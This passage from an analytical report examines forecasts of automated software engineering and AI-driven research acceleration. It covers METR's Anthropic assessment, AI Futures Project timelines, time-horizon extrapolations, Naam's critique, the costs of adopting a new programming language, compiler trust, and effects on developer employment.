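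This estimate implies a value for *r*. A 10% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6 points to the index. At 9% per point, that raises research effort by about 5.5%, which eventually makes algorithms another 5.5% more efficient. So *r* is about 0.55, and the total gain is a little over twice the first. Since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, *r* may have been lower.

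But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have added more per point than earlier ones. METR's poll figures give a sense of how close the threshold could be. Gains of 15% per point double a quantity in five points, so the condition would hold if productivity really doubled between two models less than five points apart and total research effort rose by as much. The polls are much too weak to establish this, and research effort includes computing power for experiments as well as human work.

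A shortage of computing power would most obviously weaken the feedback, because thousands of new ideas are of little use if the company can test only a hundred. Cunningham and colleagues also consider that good data may be scarce and that some algorithms may help only at larger scales. METR saw no sign that any of these problems would seriously limit Anthropic over the next 12 months. However, its view had changed several times as it received more information, and most of that analysis is redacted.

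The two studies are compatible because METR measured how fast progress was while staff and computing power were also growing, whereas Cunningham and colleagues asked what would happen if that growth stopped. The studies are not fully independent, since Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR. In METR's note on the paper, the two called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

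### What a new language would add to the loop

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved their gains using existing programming languages. A system could also try to improve the language its code is written in, but it would then have to deal with all the existing code.

At 31 cents per line, the price of Bun's port, a company with 10 million lines of code would pay $3.1 million to translate them into a new language. Bun's team found 19 new faults in about 535,000 lines within two months, and the same rate would give about 350 here. If agents needed 30% more tokens in the old language than in the new one, the same gap as between Python and a less compact language, the switch would save about $3 per developer from an average bill of $13 a day. With 100 developers and 250 working days, that is $75,000 a year, so the translation would take about 41 years to pay for itself. To justify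 the translation, a new language would need to prevent expensive faults or save a lot of human review.

Agents would also need to learn the language. A company can translate old programs into it and use them as training data, but the next model may be months away. If the language keeps changing before then, the model will learn constructs that are already out of date. Until the new model arrives, agents' mistakes in the unfamiliar language could make *r* negative by slowing work on the next improvement.

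Most companies would move their software to a new language one part at a time, so old and new code would have to work together. A shop's new code might have separate types for euros and pounds, while its old Python code stores both as plain numbers. Once an amount passes into the Python code, nothing prevents the program from adding euros to pounds. The types prevent this mistake throughout the system only after every part that handles money has moved, and the team has to maintain code in both languages until then.

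The compiler is harder to trust. Developers often write a language's compiler in the language itself and use the current version to build the next. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed that a compromised compiler can recognise its own source code and insert the same malicious instructions into every new version. Reading the source code does not reveal these instructions, because they are not in it. An accidental fault can survive in a similar way if the compiler mistranslates the part of its own code that handles a particular construct.

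One defence is to build the new compiler's source with an independent second compiler, then use the resulting compiler to build the same source again. If the process is fully repeatable, the final file should match, byte for byte, the one that the suspect compiler produces from that source. A difference shows that something is wrong. A new language has no second compiler, but agents have made one much easier to write. The check is weaker if the same model writes both compilers, because both could contain the same misinterpretation of the language's definition. A proof of correctness like CompCert's gives stronger assurance, but people still have to read the specification that defines what each construct means, and would have to reread it whenever an agent changed the language.

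## When software engineering might be largely automated

How long people will keep reading specifications and approving changes depends on how soon AI systems can do the rest of an engineer's work. Published forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, largely because forecasters are predicting different things.

### What the forecasts predict

Some companies have already passed the easiest milestone, which is for AI to write most of the code. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses harder ones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an automated coder as AI that the leading AI company would give up its human software engineers to keep using for coding, if it had to choose between them. A company can reach this point while its engineers are still valuable. Suppose it produces 100 units of software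 with engineers and AI together, 60 with AI alone and 50 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers, so it has an automated coder, but firing them would still reduce its output by two-fifths.

The group's November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), focuses on a superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

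Three other organisations collect forecasts about general AI. Metaculus is a public forecasting site. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023.

| Forecaster | Published | What has to happen | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Halstead, Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Progress is as fast as technically feasible |
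| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | As above |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None; this is a company target |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes set tests of language, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 | None |
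| Metaculus | July 2026 | "General" AI, which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | It arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | January 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

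The later dates are weak evidence about when software engineering will be automated. AI could take over all of software engineering and still fail Metaculus's harder test because no robot could build the car. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a single profession that AI could not automate would delay the milestone. The institute's dates also assume that the milestone will be reached. The expert panel gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100, so a conditional median of 2050 implies only about a 40% chance by 2050.

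Although the AI Impacts survey predates today's coding agents, its respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. That forecast is more useful for this subject than the survey's 2047 forecast.

### Why the AI Futures dates keep moving

In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group's new model had moved the forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 into the 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April, Kokotajlo had moved his median estimate for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, his estimate was November 2027.

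The group originally based these dates on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. AI Futures Project doubts that any finite value is enough. It now prefers to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is *U* today, minus 1 doubles every *D* months, and has to reach *A* for an automated coder, the wait in months is

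*D* · log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. Those estimates give 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and an arrival in May 2028. His final date is earlier mainly because growth in the full model also speeds up as AI takes over more of the work.

The estimated date depends heavily on the current uplift from AI, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff estimated it at a factor of 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from METR's unreliable late-2025 experiment, would delay it until spring 2030.

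Another estimate comes from OpenAI, which asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, agents that make up for losing 40% of a team provide an uplift of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. An uplift of 20 would make up for losing 95%. The question was hypothetical and about research teams, but the answers suggest that OpenAI was still far from having an automated coder in the autumn of 2026.

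The November revision came after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues interpret the study as showing that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. When the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

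When a model gives an observation such a low probability, either the model or the observation could be wrong. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind it. The different methods are not independent confirmation either, because most depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, although it thought they were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

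The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A forecast based on time horizons needs less judgment but makes strong assumptions. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month has about 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes

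log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, this would take about 12 months. At the rate METR found for the whole period since GPT-2, one doubling every 7 months, it would take about 24 months. The starting date is March 2026, so the predicted dates are spring 2027 and spring 2028.

A stricter milestone puts the date much later. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of about a year, down from an earlier estimate of three years. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours.

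| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One month, 80% success | 5.4 | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| One year, 80% success | 9.0 | Late 2028 | Mid-2031 |

These dates depend on several assumptions:

- **The starting point is right.** The 16 hours were at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure. If the true figure was 32, every date for 50% success moves one doubling closer.
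- **The rate stays constant.** Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.
- **Longer tasks do not become harder in a new way.** METR had few tasks above 16 hours to check this.
- **Companies keep increasing computing power and do not deliberately slow down.**
- **The benchmark resembles real work.** Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

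A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted in early 2026 that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing power. When that share is 1%, a company can do ten times as much reinforcement learning by increasing its total computing power by 9%, but when the share is 50%, it needs 5.5 times as much total computing power. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was still 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared in METR's data.

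### Naam's case that real work lags far behind

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these charts mislead people about both the current level and the rate of progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their researchers actually gave to agents. His 80% horizons of 16 and 9 minutes are far below the benchmark extrapolations and less than a hundredth of what the original AI 2027 scenario implied.

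A gap of constant size only delays the forecast dates. His figure for OpenAI, a factor of 33, is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the fast rate and 35 months at the slow one. His more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

OpenAI's own success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks allow a rough check. Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives these horizons:

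| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

Each curve passes through only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the measured range. Still, they are consistent with Naam's view that the 80% horizon has barely moved. The 50% horizon, however, has grown almost as fast as the benchmarks. The 80% horizon has probably lagged because many failures on short tasks have little to do with length. An ambiguous request from a researcher or a broken tool can make even a five-minute task fail.

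Naam's argument is therefore strongest for work that agents must finish without anyone checking it. The 50% horizon is more relevant when an engineer can reject a bad result and try again.

His critics can also point out that if researchers give agents harder tasks as they improve, the measured success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI has not published enough detail to calculate the size of this effect.

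Another reply is that outsiders see progress late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when the data include its unreleased models. This answers people who study public benchmarks better than it answers Naam, whose data come from inside the companies. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR disagrees about computing power, but outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the redacted evidence.

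### How earlier predictions turned out

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He said that within twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

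Amodei said "the code" without limiting it to any company, and in that sense his first prediction was wrong. There is no sign that AI wrote 90% of the world's new code by September 2025. That October, he said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and some of its customers, which is a much narrower claim. Even that is doubtful, since Anthropic's figure for its merged code in May 2026 was "over 80%". The mid-sized company studied by He and colleagues reached about 90% in April 2026, seven months after the deadline. The word "may" makes the second prediction almost impossible to disprove, but it was wrong as a description of the whole industry in March 2026.

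| Prediction | Deadline | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry; some companies came close later |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all of the code | March 2026 | Wrong for the industry, but hedged |
| AI 2027, April 2025: coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027 | End of 2027 | Probably came true early, if METR is right about Anthropic |
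| Amodei, January 2026: AI handles most software engineering end to end in 6–12 months | January 2027 | Still open, but unlikely |
| Greenblatt, for 2026: AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.15–1.3 | End of 2026 | Too low, if METR is right |

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports Amodei's January prediction at Davos. Agents at OpenAI still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so AI was unlikely to be handling most software engineering from start to finish by January. Observer also quotes Boris Cherny as saying that month that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated. Both could have been true, since AI can write nearly all of a company's code without being able to complete most engineering tasks on its own.

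The AI 2027 scenario appeared in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarises its claim that coding agents would trigger an explosion in AI ability during 2027. Kokotajlo says his own timelines were already longer than that when the group published the scenario.

The group has graded its own scenario several times. In February 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, and in August at 70–90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group also acknowledged that some predictions were clearly wrong. China had not merged its AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power, and the public paid less attention to AI than predicted. The group's estimates of the pace depend on which measures it includes.

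Amodei's predicted dates have been too early, but if METR's estimate is right, some careful forecasters underestimated progress in 2026.

### What could hold automation back

Even if a model could complete month-long tasks in METR's tests, people might still have to do much of software engineering, partly because requirements are often unclear. This also makes it harder to train models on such work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

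The evidence on judgment is mixed. Models have designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. On the other hand, AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the skill of picking promising ideas, on tasks with checkable answers. When a requirement is unclear, such as whether an April return lowers the shop's March total, an agent can also ask, which takes a minute. Unclear requirements are therefore a bigger obstacle to full automation than to reducing the number of engineers a company needs.

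Verification affects how much time an agent saves. Suppose a task takes an engineer 3 hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and giving instructions and checking the result take half an hour. If the engineer does the job by hand after every failure, the average is

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

This saves about 30% if the engineer catches every failure. If instructions and checking took more than 1.4 hours, the agent would save nothing. At 90% success the average falls to 0.8 hours, most of it spent on instructions and checking. As agents improve, verification therefore becomes a larger part of the remaining work, and speeding up checking becomes more valuable than raising the success rate further.

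Maintenance problems can build up over many changes, so they are hard to measure on single tasks. Suppose agents make 300 changes a month, 1% of them contain a fault that the tests miss, and the team finds a tenth of the hidden faults each month. The number of hidden faults will settle at 30, when the team finds three a month and the agents add three. If agents make three times as many changes with the same fault rate, it will settle at 90. Agents can also look for old faults, which could prevent this rise. Coding agents have not been in use long enough for any published forecast to rest on data about how well they maintain large systems over several years.

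Accountability is less of an obstacle to automation than it may seem. When software injures a customer or destroys data, the law usually holds a company responsible, and it doesn't require the company's engineers to have written the code. Under a European Union directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, software makers can be liable for such harm to consumers even when nobody was at fault. This gives companies a reason to keep people approving risky changes, but a much weaker reason to employ people to write them.

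Cost could delay automation even once it is technically possible. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, up 62% in a month. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than four times the median pay of an American software developer. On the same basis, researchers in the top tenth use at least $5.75 million worth a year. OpenAI pays less than customer prices, however, and its researchers' use is unusually heavy compared with that of an average Claude Code user, who costs only about $3,250 a year.

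Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says that the powerful AI Anthropic predicts by early 2027 could do nearly all the remote work of almost any one company, but that there might not be enough computing power to do this for every company at once.

### Automated tasks and lost jobs

If agents halve the work needed for each piece of software, employment need not halve, because customers may buy more when the price falls. Suppose labour is the only cost, productivity rises by a factor of *k*, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. If *e* is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price, employment is multiplied by

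*k*^(*e* − 1)

When productivity doubles, employment falls by 29% if *e* is 0.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and rises by 41% if *e* is 1.5. The formula applies only while each piece of software still needs some human work.

Official projections are weaker for jobs that consist mostly of writing code than for software development more broadly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of software developers, quality analysts and testers to grow by 15% between 2024 and 2034. It expected the number of computer programmers, a smaller group who mostly write and test code, to fall by 6%. Both projections are based on fairly gradual change and would be badly wrong if an automated coder arrived in 2027.

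The clearest effect so far is on young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used data from a large American payroll company. It found that by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held up. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

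The update covers all of the most exposed occupations, not only software. A gap between groups can grow when employers hire fewer beginners, so it doesn't mean that they dismissed a fifth of their young staff. AI is a plausible cause, since a beginner's tasks are often short, well defined and easy to check. But the fall among young developers began before coding agents were in wide use, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Coding agents therefore can't explain how the fall started, though they may have helped prolong it.
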